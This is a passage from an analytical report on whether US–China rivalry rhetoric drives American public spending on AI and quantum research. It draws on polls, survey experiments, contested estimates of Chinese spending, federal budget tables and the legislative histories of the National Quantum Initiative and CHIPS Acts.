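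Coenen and colleagues gave no evidence that this has happened. Four years later, Schmidt, Artaud and colleagues (2025), in *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies*, still listed the self-fulfilling prophecy as a topic for research. The best-known precedent is the American nuclear build-up. McInerney cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that American leaders built up their arsenal largely because they wrongly believed that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union was ahead.

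Europeans have also used race language. In the *Quantum Manifesto* of 2016, quoted by Coenen and colleagues, European officials and universities declared that "a world-wide race for technology and talent has started" and called for an ambitious European programme. They used the race to argue for public money, but they worried that Europe would fall behind the rest of the world. A researcher who only counted the word "race" would wrongly record the manifesto as US–China framing.

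In *Democratization of Quantum Technologies*, Seskir, Umbrello and colleagues (2022) argue that treating quantum technology as an arena for geopolitics shuts out students from certain countries, drives away researchers who don't want to do military work, and discourages scientists from explaining their research to the public. They also argue that it moves research money towards organisations with security priorities. Their example is quantum radar, a proposed way of detecting objects with entangled light, on which most research takes place in organisations that work for the military or have close ties to it. Such organisations might dominate this research anyway, since armed forces are the obvious customers for radar. Still, race framing could change what public money buys without changing the amount, and budget totals would not show that effect.

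Those who defend the framing usually reply that it is accurate. Williams, for instance, regards AI as a contest between peers. Ferrazzini considers strategic competition in quantum technology real, but stresses that scientists in rival countries also publish openly and could gain a great deal by working together. McInerney accepts that American criticism of Chinese authoritarianism is legitimate, but objects to turning it into a conflict between cultures. A defender could therefore stop describing the rivalry as a clash of civilisations and still call it a race.

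Defenders can also doubt that gentler language would make much difference, because governments react to what their rivals do. A text analysis of Chinese official language from 2005 to 2022, described in Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*, offers some support for this. It found that worries about technological risk rose when Beijing discovered what the United States could do and was doing. Harsh language may still matter if it leads to actions that alarm the other side.

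Seskir and colleagues also consider the reply that a democracy can keep quantum technology under democratic control by developing its own. They answer that this control is limited, because military secrecy hides the research from citizens and people in other countries get no say. Even if the reply is right, it is an argument for techno-nationalist spending, not for a race.

### What Americans tell pollsters

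The most recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 and asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent called it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

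Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. Thirty-six percent said China and 12 percent said the United States, although the strongest models come from American companies. Eighteen percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure.

If fear of falling behind made people want to lead, the groups most convinced that China is ahead should care most about American leadership. Pew's results run the other way for both sex and party:

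| Group | Say China is more advanced | Say US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 34% |

These are averages for large groups, so people in each group who think China is ahead may still care more than the rest. The groups also differ in other attitudes. Republicans may value leadership because they like national strength in general, or because a Republican president has told them that the country is in a race. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. But the table does not support the idea that believing China is ahead is enough to make Americans want to win.

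RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, reported stronger agreement in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Respondents rated the importance of American world leadership in AI development and use from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or more. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, 38 percent chose 10, and again 72 percent chose 6 or more.

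RAND's 72 percent is higher than Pew's 43 percent mostly because RAND's figure includes lukewarm support, such as a rating of 6 out of 10. Pew's figure rises to 77 percent if it includes people who answered "somewhat important". The two surveys used different questions and scales, so they cannot show whether support rose or fell between 2025 and 2026.

RAND also found that, after controlling for sex, education and age, people who said they knew AI applications well rated American leadership as more important but were about as concerned as others about a Chinese lead. RAND concluded that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about Chinese leadership comes from broader views of China. This is plausible, and it bears on whether the race explains government investment, because people would still have the first motive if the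 rivalry ended. But RAND inferred these motives from a correlation, and people who follow AI closely may also have read more about the race.

From these answers, RAND concluded that the public agrees with the Trump administration that winning should be a top national priority. The questions don't support so strong a conclusion, because they didn't ask people to rank AI against health care, defence or lower taxes. The AI Action Plan can't have produced the agreement, since the White House published it after RAND finished the survey. RAND also notes that many Americans are happy to use Chinese technology. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app on both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and a third of American adults say they use TikTok. Concern about China evidently doesn't stop people from using free Chinese products, and it may not make them willing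 to fund American technology through their taxes.

### Experiments on mentioning the rival

Polls record what people think after years of hearing about China. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Differences in the groups' answers show the effect of the texts. Wood, Hoy and Pryke (2020) used this method in *The Effect of Geostrategic Competition on Public Attitudes to Aid* to study foreign aid, another kind of public spending that governments justify by competition with China.

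The researchers surveyed 2,001 Australians of voting age in May and June 2019. One group read nothing. Another read a measured news report that China had become an important donor to the Pacific islands but Australia still gave over five times as much. A third read a forceful version, headlined "Chinese aid buys power in the Pacific", which warned of Chinese military bases near Australia. Everyone then answered questions about how much aid Australia should give, how much of it should go to the Pacific, and whether it should mainly serve Australia's interests or help people in poor countries.

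Both texts made people less likely to say that Australia gave too much aid and more likely to want aid focused on the Pacific. The forceful version moved opinion by about ten percentage points on each question. Its effects were slightly larger than the measured version's, but the difference could be due to chance. In this case, more alarming language was not clearly more persuasive than a plain statement that China was spending more.

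People who read about China were less likely to want aid to serve the national interest and more likely to want it to help people in poor countries, the opposite of what Wood and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that Australians may see China as a threat mainly to the Pacific islands and not to themselves. When they repeated the experiment with 1,147 New Zealanders, using only a measured text, they got similar results on the amount and destination of aid. Support for serving the national interest also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the Australian data, the measured text's effect on that support is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for respondents' backgrounds.

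This is some of the better evidence for the approval claim, because a reminder of Chinese competition made a budget more popular. It also shows that officials and the public can support the same spending for different reasons. But the comparison group read nothing, so part of the effect may have come from reading about needy Pacific islands rather than about China. A text about rising Japanese or French aid would have tested that.

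Reactions also vary by country. Wood and colleagues cite an experiment in Japan in which information about China as a rival donor made people less willing to cut aid to governments that violate human rights. The effect was strongest among those most worried that China was a danger to Japan. Americans, whose leaders describe China as a direct competitor, might react more like the Japanese than the Australians.

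An experiment in China dealt more directly with technology, though not with public spending. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. Larsen (2021) preregistered the study in *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, with dates from May to September 2021, so the answers predate the American chip controls of 2022.

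Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the result, because men and people with a college education reacted most strongly. This evidence is indirect, since these groups differ from others in many ways besides nationalism. Still, the experiment shows that reminding people of the rivalry can make them say they would give up some of their own privacy. Willingness to share data might not extend to paying taxes. The Chinese government also doesn't need voters' approval for its technology budget.

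### From opinion to appropriations

Neither experiment measured support for spending on research or industry, so applying their results to AI and quantum budgets is an extrapolation. Talk of a race can raise a budget through public opinion only if voters hear it, believe it, want more spending as a result, and make legislators notice. Wood and colleagues cite earlier research in which public preferences influenced how much aid governments gave, so the last step is possible. It is much less certain that this happens with quantum computing, which few voters follow.

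Studies of official texts cannot show whether the race leads governments to invest, because a speechwriter can cite it to justify a programme that officials have already decided to fund. The Pew and RAND polls measured what people believe, but their questions did not mention cost. Someone who rates the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10 may expect companies to pay for it, as the Trump administration perhaps did when it requested less money for AI research in 2026.

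A more direct test would be to present the same proposal, such as $1 billion for quantum research, to several randomly chosen groups. One group would be told that the money would keep the United States ahead of China, another that it would create jobs, and a third only the price. If the China group were clearly the most willing to pay, that would directly support the approval claim. If all the groups answered similarly, race talk would look more like a label, at least for voters. It could still persuade members of the appropriations committees, who write the quantum budget with little public attention.

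## What the budget records show

Both governments publish budgets, but neither publishes a full account of what it spends on AI or quantum technology. Researchers have to assemble totals from partial records, and their estimates for the same country can differ by a factor of ten or more. An American official who worries about Chinese spending is reacting to one of these estimates, so it matters where they come from.

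### Why the totals disagree

Government accounts list spending by ministry and programme, and few programmes have "AI" in their names. American agencies have reported their AI research separately since the 2020 budget request, because a presidential order required it. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme collects the figures in two categories. Core spending goes to projects mainly about AI, such as new methods of machine learning. Crosscutting spending is the AI portion of projects mainly about something else, such as robots or large datasets.

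The crosscutting part depends heavily on agencies' own judgement. The NSTC estimates that it accounts for $1.8 billion of the $4.2 billion AI research budget for 2025, and more than half of it belongs to the National Institutes of Health. So much of the American AI research budget is medical research, which would be hard to attribute to fear of China.

Chinese spending figures are often amounts announced rather than amounts paid. In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry, and Western writers compared it with US government spending on AI research. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) called the comparison misleading in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). As far as they could tell, the Tianjin money was not an annual sum, was not specifically for research,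 did not come from the central government and had not been paid out.

Guidance funds, which rely on outside investors for most of their capital, cause the largest errors of this kind. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a study for CSET, reports that by the end of 2018 China had over a thousand of these funds, with combined targets of more than $1.7 trillion but only about $584 billion in committed capital. It also reports that most funds spread their spending over as many as ten years. The funds also buy shares in companies, which may spend little of the proceeds on research. The American equivalent would be venture capital, which federal research budgets don't include.

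The American totals omit classified programmes, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes, and China does not publish its military research budget.

### Chinese AI spending, from $70 billion to $138 million

In July 2018 General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that this was government money or that it was for research, and the Air Force did not publish the method behind the estimate. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to invest in AI research in 2020.

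Acharya and Arnold tried to check such claims against Chinese records for 2018. They started with the finance ministry's figures for all government research and looked for programmes that described their projects in enough detail to estimate how much of the money went to AI.

For basic research, they used grants from China's National Natural Science Foundation. A keyword search found that 3.1 percent of the grant money went to AI-related projects. Under the foundation's own categories, the share was 1.2 percent for AI alone and 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied research, they read funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs. Of 594 sub-projects, 22 met a strict definition of AI and 85 met a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems. Assuming that each sub-project within a programme received an equal share of its money, they estimated that 3 to 13 percent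 of the funding went to AI. They rounded the top of the range down to 10 percent because much of the generous count was probably hardware.

The military estimate was closer to guesswork. The ministry had not itemised $44.8 billion of its science spending. Acharya and Arnold assumed, as an upper limit, that all of it was military, that 60 percent of it paid for research and that the armed forces gave AI about the same priority as civilian agencies did.

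| Research in China, 2018 | Total | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from these figures, which is sensible because most of the total comes from brief descriptions of proposed projects. But the method can still rule out extreme claims. For China to have spent $70 billion of public money on AI research, AI would have to account for more than three-quarters of all the research spending in the table. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China probably spent a few billion dollars, about the same order of magnitude as the United States planned to spend in 2020. They separately estimated that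 guidance funds could have invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018, but suspected that the actual amount was lower.

Colvin and colleagues reached a very different number for the same year, $138 million. They counted $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the key programmes and $82 million from "megaprojects", which are large state efforts in priority fields. They also used the American definition of core AI, so they included a robotics project only if it was mainly about AI. CSET counted between $211 million and $452 million for the same three sources, so the stricter definition explains only a small part of the gap.

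Most of the gap arises because Acharya and Arnold applied the AI shares they had found to the whole Chinese research budget. Colvin and colleagues chose not to, because the science foundation and the key programmes paid for only about 10 percent of China's civilian government research, and programmes known to fund AI may not be typical of the rest. Their $138 million is therefore a lower bound on civilian AI spending, and quoting it as China's AI budget would be the same kind of mistake as quoting the $70 billion.

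These estimates are eight years out of date, and more recent figures tend to measure something else. In June 2025 analysts at Bank of America forecast that capital spending on AI in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with up to $56 billion from government. That $56 billion would be about thirteen times the American federal AI research budget. But it is a bank's forecast, and it includes spending on things like data centres, which American companies mostly build with their own money. The forecast suggests that the Chinese state now spends far more on AI than it did in 2018, but it does not show how much of the increase is for research.

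### The $15.3 billion figure for Chinese quantum spending

The best-known number in quantum policy is the $15.3 billion that the Chinese government has supposedly invested. It comes from McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor*, first published in 2022, which described it as announced government investment. In *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify*, Marin Ivezic reports that McKinsey estimated Chinese government spending from press searches and expert interviews, and never explained how it reached this total. Ivezic runs a quantum consultancy and thinks China could win the race, so he has no obvious reason to play down its spending.

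Later writers have often dropped McKinsey's qualifications. *America is the undisputed world leader in quantum computing*, a Fortune commentary by Kim and Monroe (2024), put the United States ahead but claimed in its headline that China was spending eight times as much on quantum computing. It described the $15 billion as money for quantum computers, although McKinsey's total covered all quantum technology, including the communication networks on which China has concentrated.

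The eight-to-one ratio has not lasted either. McKinsey's 2022 comparison used $1.9 billion for the United States and $15.3 billion for China. By 2023, its US figure was $3.8 billion. CSIS's *Quick Take* compared that with the same Chinese figure, so China's supposed advantage had halved to four to one.

Part of the Chinese total probably comes from the many reports that China spent $10 billion on the National Laboratory for Quantum Information Sciences in Hefei. Inside Quantum Technology's *China Outspending the US in Quantum Technology 10 Times Over* (2019) compared this sum with $1.2 billion of American money over five years, but noted that the $10 billion was disputed. The Wire China, a business magazine, found a provincial government release that put the first phase of construction at less than $1 billion. It also quoted RAND researchers who could not find the $10 billion in Chinese-language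 media and blamed a common translation error. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so a translator can easily add a zero. Ivezic traces the number to Chinese provincial media in 2017, which contradicts RAND on this point, and mentions that someone may instead have added the cost of satellites and networks to that of the laboratory.

Lu Chaoyang, a leading physicist at the University of Science and Technology of China, told Foreign Policy in 2023 that the real total was "maybe 25 percent" of $15 billion, or just under $4 billion. Lu is well placed to know what laboratories like his receive, but he may not see what provinces, state-owned companies and the armed forces spend. He also had a reason to make the sum sound small, since he had complained in 2021 that Chinese physicists were "still waiting for the real money".

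Other estimates are much higher. McKinsey reportedly took a figure of $150 billion from an unpublished five-year plan, but MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, could not verify it. In late 2025 China launched a National Venture Guidance Fund with a target of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), along with three regional funds worth about $17.5 billion. Many reports described this as quantum money, but Ivezic points out that the regional funds also cover AI, chips and hydrogen, and that nobody has published the quantum share.

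Those who take the threat most seriously reply that hidden spending matters more than published spending. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Federici (2025) describes "industrial-scale funding" and says the commission assumes that China is deliberately hiding its most advanced quantum programmes. This could well be true, because a state building a codebreaking machine would not advertise it, but no published budget could count as evidence against the claim. Federici also warns that Chinese secrecy makes comparisons difficult and increases the risk of miscalculation.

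The safest conclusion is that China has spent at least several billion dollars. American agencies reported spending $4.1 billion on quantum research from 2019 to 2023. If Lu's estimate is right, the two governments have spent similar amounts, though his estimate may cover a longer period. A false number can still influence a budget if officials believe it. Rivalry would then have motivated the officials, even though they were responding to spending that never took place.

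### American research money, year by year

The American records are much better, but they don't form a consistent series. The quantum column below comes from the National Science and Technology Council's (NSTC) *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024). For AI, Colvin and colleagues give the official estimate for 2020, FedScoop reported the figures for 2021 and 2022, and NITRD and the NSTC published the rest. The AI totals from 2023 include supplemental money. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

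| Fiscal year | AI research ($ million) | Quantum research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 456 |
| 2020 | 974 (civilian, requested) | 690 |
| 2021 | 1,500 (civilian, enacted) | 851 |
| 2022 | 1,700 (civilian, requested) | 1,041 |
| 2023 | 3,207 | 1,036 |
| 2024 | 3,911 | 1,006 (enacted) |
| 2025 | 4,191 (estimated) | 998 (requested) |
| 2026 | 2,823 (requested) | – |

The jump in reported AI research funding after 2022 is partly an accounting change, because the later totals include the Defense Department and the earlier ones do not. Agencies also first reported $3.0 billion for 2024 and later raised the figure to $3.9 billion, and supplemental money from Congress explains little of the difference. The NSTC says that actual spending tends to exceed requests in fields like AI because researchers submit more proposals and agencies fund them. Agencies may also have started to label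 more of their work as AI. If so, some of the growth came from scientists following a promising method and did not require a decision to outspend China.

Federal funding for quantum research more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. The National Science and Technology Council attributes much of the growth to programmes under the National Quantum Initiative Act, which it says was motivated by the prospects for jobs and security. Rivalry was also part of the official case for investment. The National Quantum Initiative's *QIS Budget* page reproduces a statement on Trump's 2021 budget, which promised to double investment in key industries "in a time of great power competition".

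Growth then stopped. Spending stayed close to $1 billion a year from 2022 to 2025 while prices rose, so its real value fell. A budget that closely followed the rivalry should have grown in those years, when the US imposed chip controls and alarm about Chinese technology was rising. The plateau may partly reflect research centres with fixed five-year budgets, but it is hard to reconcile with an arms race in which each side sets its yearly spending in response to the other's. Only about $200 million a year of the total goes to quantum computing, according to *Quantum Computing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rest pays for sensors, networks and basic science.

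Budget records give very different pictures of US military AI spending. The Pentagon requested about $800 million for AI for 2021 and about $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, it gave autonomous systems their own category and requested $13.4 billion for them. Much of that would buy drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it does not mean that AI spending rose sevenfold. In the NSTC's figures, which cover only unclassified research, military AI spending would fall by a quarter in 2026, from $855 million to $636 million.

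Arms-race theory fits the spending on drones better than the spending on research, since a government that feared war with China would want weapons soon. But the war in Ukraine had shown armies what cheap drones could do, so the Pentagon had a reason to buy them whatever China did.

### What advisers urged, what Congress authorised and what it paid

If the rivalry explains spending, spending should rise after an official body tells Congress that the United States is losing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave Congress that warning in March 2021. It urged Congress to double funding for civilian AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, and urged the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025.

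The commission's schedule called for spending on civilian AI research to reach $16 billion in 2025. It was about $3.3 billion, according to the NSTC's figures, and Trump requested about $2.2 billion for 2026. The shortfall doesn't prove that Congress ignored the commission's argument, since commissions usually ask for more than they expect to get, and civilian spending did grow after 2021. But it grew far less than the commission thought the danger required. Private companies were also investing so much in AI that legislators could easily conclude the country was keeping up.

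The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a stricter test because Congress itself set the funding targets, authorising steep increases for the National Science Foundation (NSF).

| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.5 billion, plus supplemental money |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $8.8 billion |

The White House requested $11.3 billion for the foundation for 2024, well below the authorised sum, citing American leadership in AI and other new technologies, competitiveness and national security. Congress provided less than it had the year before. By 2025 the foundation was receiving little more than half of what the act authorised.

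One reason is that Congress had capped civilian spending in the 2023 debt-ceiling agreement, which was unrelated to China. Another is that an authorisation provides no money, so a legislator can vote for $16.7 billion to beat China without having to cut another programme or raise a tax. The race argument may win votes for a target but still fail when appropriators have to divide a fixed sum. The same law provided more than $50 billion outright for the chip industry, whose factories would create jobs in particular districts. Rivalry alone does not explain why Congress funded the factories and not the laboratories.

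The early quantum programme is only an apparent exception, because the amounts offered and spent cover different work. The 2018 act offered $1.2 billion over five years for new work at three civilian agencies. The $4.1 billion that agencies spent from 2019 to 2023 also includes military research and programmes that already existed. This difference in coverage also undermines the 2019 claim that China was spending ten times as much as the United States, which compared a doubtful Chinese total with only part of the American one.

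### Whether AI and quantum escaped the cuts

Because Trump's budget for 2026 proposed deep cuts to science, it shows what the administration wanted to protect. It requested $181.4 billion for all federal research and development, 6 percent less than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Defence research would rise by 23 percent, but only because the budget counted on $37.1 billion of supplemental money. The Congressional Research Service calculated that defence research would have fallen by 18 percent without it. Outside the Pentagon, the proposed cut comes to roughly a third.

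Quantum research was the clearest exception. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that Trump proposed cutting the NSF by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, while telling Congress to keep its AI and quantum funding at current levels. The NSF's own tables show $230 million planned for quantum in 2024 and $231 million requested for 2026. The Quantum Insider's *White House Budget Preserves Quantum Funding* (2025) noted that the budget contained no new quantum initiatives, so the administration was protecting the field without expanding it.

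AI did less well. These are the proposed changes from the 2025 estimates, calculated from the NSTC's tables:

| Category | Proposed change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core AI research | −22% |
| AI within other computing programmes | −46% |
| All AI research | −33% |
| Computing research unrelated to AI | −33% |

The administration proposed to cut AI research by as much as the rest of computing. Projects with AI as their main subject would get some protection, but AI work within medical and other programmes would shrink along with those programmes. Core AI research at the NSF would fall by a quarter, despite the promise to maintain it. The only computing category due to grow was electronics, where the Pentagon's research agency planned to spend more. Chips are central to the contest with China, so this increase fits the rivalry claim better than any of the AI figures do.

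The table probably exaggerates the cuts, because actual spending tends to exceed requests. Trump's request for AI research was 15 percent lower than the $3.3 billion that President Joe Biden requested for 2025. Congress also gave all five agencies that the Congressional Research Service examined more research money than Trump had requested. The cuts are therefore evidence of the administration's priorities rather than of what agencies received.

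The language of the requests changed more than the sums, and the request for AI fell as the language became harsher, the opposite of what the approval claim would suggest. Biden's request for 2024, as summarized by NITRD, presented computing research as a way to "advance health, tackle the climate crisis" and bring prosperity and security. It included $3.1 billion for AI. Two years later, the NSTC described the aim as global dominance, and the AI request was $2.8 billion.

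GAO reports that in September 2025 the White House told agencies to treat quantum information science as one of five research priorities for the 2027 budget. *Quantum Information Science Landscape 2025*, a guide to federal funding, forecast that new initiatives would follow. The White House guidance, the proposed rise in military quantum spending and the company awards of May 2026 suggest that the plateau in quantum spending is ending. The timing could reflect Chinese progress, but the shift also follows a year in which quantum technology attracted far more private investment.

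### Public money beside private money

Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, which is 68 times the federal AI research budget for that year. If private investment stayed at that level in 2026, it would be about a hundred times what Trump requested. The comparison is rough, though no plausible correction would bring the two sums close together. Investors' money also pays for computers, salaries and advertising, and the federal figure leaves out most government purchases of AI.

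At that ratio, an official who badly wanted to beat China could decide that another billion dollars for universities would make little difference, while faster permits for data centres might make a lot. The proposed cuts to AI also partly fit the market-failure theory, in which public funding falls as private funding rises. The fit is imperfect because the administration proposed much the same cuts for computing research that private investors show little interest in.

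The state plays a much larger role in AI funding in China than in the United States. Private AI investment in China was about $12 billion in 2025. The guidance funds' estimated $184 billion from 2000 to 2023 averages nearly $8 billion a year, and most of it probably came late in the period. Comparing only government budgets will therefore make China look more committed to AI than the United States, when part of the difference is that private investors provide more of the funding in the United States.

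The contrast was even sharper in quantum technology. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) cites a RAND count of $44 million in capital for Chinese quantum start-ups, against $1.28 billion for American ones. Chinese firms have since raised much more. The Jamestown Foundation's *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* (2026) puts their cumulative financing at $1.6 billion by mid-March 2026, a fifth of it raised that quarter. Not all of this money is private. When Origin Quantum, one of the leading companies, raised $148 million in 2022, most of the investors were state-owned venture firms.

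The Chinese state has also taken over work that companies used to fund. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023 and gave the equipment to a university, and Baidu handed its laboratory to a government-backed institute in Beijing a few weeks later. Federici writes that private firms reportedly closed their laboratories under pressure from officials who wanted central control. If that is right, some of the growth in China's public quantum budget replaces private research that the government discouraged. The motive would also have been control at home as much as competition with the United States.

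## American spending decisions traced step by step

Researchers use process tracing to try to find out why legislators chose a particular budget total, since the total alone can't show this. They reconstruct a single decision from drafts, hearings, votes and participants' accounts, then check whether each supposed cause came early enough to influence the decision and had the effects they would expect.

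The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a "hoop test" rules a claim out. For example, if officials had fixed a programme's budget before they learned of any Chinese progress, fear of that progress could not have determined the sum. Passing the test proves little, because rival claims may pass it too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely if the claim were false, such as a memo in which a budget official raises a figure because of a Chinese experiment. Historians often find such memos only decades later, so their absence from the record of a recent decision is weak evidence against the claim.

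A researcher can weigh the rivalry claim by checking whether Chinese progress came before the proposal, the approval claim by whether talk of China won votes, and the label claim by whether the sum changed. Public records preserve what people argued much better than what they privately thought, so researchers can use them to weaken a claim more easily than to confirm one.

### The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018

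Scientists and companies proposed the national quantum programme. In June 2017 the National Photonics Initiative, an alliance of optics societies and firms, called on the government to create one. China had launched its Micius satellite ten months earlier, but Britain's national programme dated from 2013, and the European Union had announced a €1 billion effort in 2016. American advocates cited all three when they warned that their country was moving too slowly.

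The House science committee took up the idea in October 2017, at a hearing on American leadership in quantum technology. Officials from three research agencies testified, followed by an IBM executive, a physicist who had co-founded a quantum computing company, and a scientist from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. All of them came from institutions that might receive some of the money. Foreign competition, including from China, was already a theme at this hearing, which took place eight months before there was a bill.

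Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, introduced the bill in June 2018. It allowed $80 million a year for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), up to five research centres at the NSF at $10 million a year each, and up to five at the Department of Energy at $25 million a year each. Those ceilings add up to $255 million a year, or $1.275 billion over five years, which most accounts round down to $1.2 billion. The law that Trump signed in December had the same ceilings, so whatever members heard about China in those six months did not change the total.

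The House passed the bill by voice vote, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and the House approved the final version by 348 votes to 11. So there is no visible point at which the China argument saved the bill from defeat. The argument may have mattered earlier, by getting the committee's leaders interested. Or members may have agreed easily because the bill was cheap, at less than 0.2 percent of federal research spending a year. The law's stated purpose was the "continued leadership" of the United States, and its text does not name China.

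The rivalry claim passes its hoop test here because China launched the Micius satellite before the proposal. But researchers who had long worked in the field wrote the plan, and they had reasons to want it that did not depend on China. They argued for it by pointing to European and Chinese programmes. This sequence resembles the one the approval claim describes, but nobody can show the bill would have failed without that argument.

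### The attempts to renew it

The act expired in autumn 2023 (Nextgov/FCW, *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments*, 2026). That November the House science committee unanimously approved a renewal, but the full House never voted on it. A Senate version from December 2024, worth $2.7 billion over five years, lapsed within weeks when that Congress ended.

Senators tried again on 8 January 2026. U.S. Congress' *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) lists ten sponsors, five from each party. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on 14 April. The Office of Todd Young's *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (2026) presented it as vital to national security and economic competitiveness. Young, an Indiana Republican, said more bluntly that the country needed talent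 and research capabilities to "outcompete China", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Senate Commerce Committee advances Young's bipartisan quantum tech bill* (2026).

The House science committee approved its own version by voice vote on 29 April. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, had made a different case at a hearing in January. In her prepared statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement at Hearing on Quantum Technology* (Lofgren, 2026), she attributed America's long lead in the field to investment by universities, industry and government. That argument for public money does not depend on having a rival.

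Members of both committees used amendments to spread the bills' benefits more widely. One Senate amendment extended the research to neighbouring fields such as materials science, according to Nextgov/FCW. A House amendment from Laura Gillen, a New York Democrat, supports regional quantum projects, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. Neither change has much to do with China, but each gives more universities and districts a reason to support the bill.

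After the committee votes, both bills still needed votes by the full chambers. Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative* (2026) listed several differences between them that negotiators still had to settle. If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

For three years, legislators of both parties have agreed that renewing the quantum act matters and have repeatedly approved the renewal in committee, but it had not become law by the summer of 2026. If alarm about China were enough to produce a quantum law, this one should have passed long before then. Defenders of the rivalry claim can fairly reply that the delay did little harm, because Congress kept funding quantum research at about $1 billion a year. But this also means that the funding depends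 less on the act than its supporters suggest.

### The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

In this case, the argument about China came before the bill. In November 2019 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic minority leader, told a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the government should put $100 billion into AI, quantum computing and other technologies to keep up with China. In May 2020 Schumer and Senator Todd Young turned the idea into the Endless Frontier Act. The bill would have given a new technology directorate at the NSF $100 billion over five years and spent another $10 billion on regional technology hubs, but it contained no subsidies for chip factories.

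Those came from a separate bill by Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in June 2020. Congress wrote much of it into the annual defence law of January 2021, but without money. Schumer then combined the two proposals, and their fortunes diverged:

| Stage | Authorised for the NSF's technology directorate, over five years | Provided outright for chips |
|---|---|---|
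| Endless Frontier Act, May 2020 | $100 billion | nothing |
| Senate bill, June 2021 | $29 billion | $52 billion |
| Final law, August 2022 | $20 billion | $52.7 billion |

The sum for the directorate fell by four-fifths during these two years, even though talk of China did not fade. The biggest cut came in the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2021, where senators whose states have national laboratories wanted more of the money to go to the Department of Energy. The leaders of the House science committee disliked building science policy around competition with China, and their version aimed the new directorate at problems such as climate change. Rivalry with China may explain why the proposal existed but not its size, which depended on who would receive the money.

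The chip money grew from nothing to more than $50 billion and then hardly changed. One competing explanation for this funding is the chip shortage that began during the pandemic. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) cites the shortage as background to the 2021 authorisation. But the shortage doesn't adequately explain where the idea came from, because Cornyn and Warner introduced their bill about half a year before carmakers began to halt production for lack of chips.

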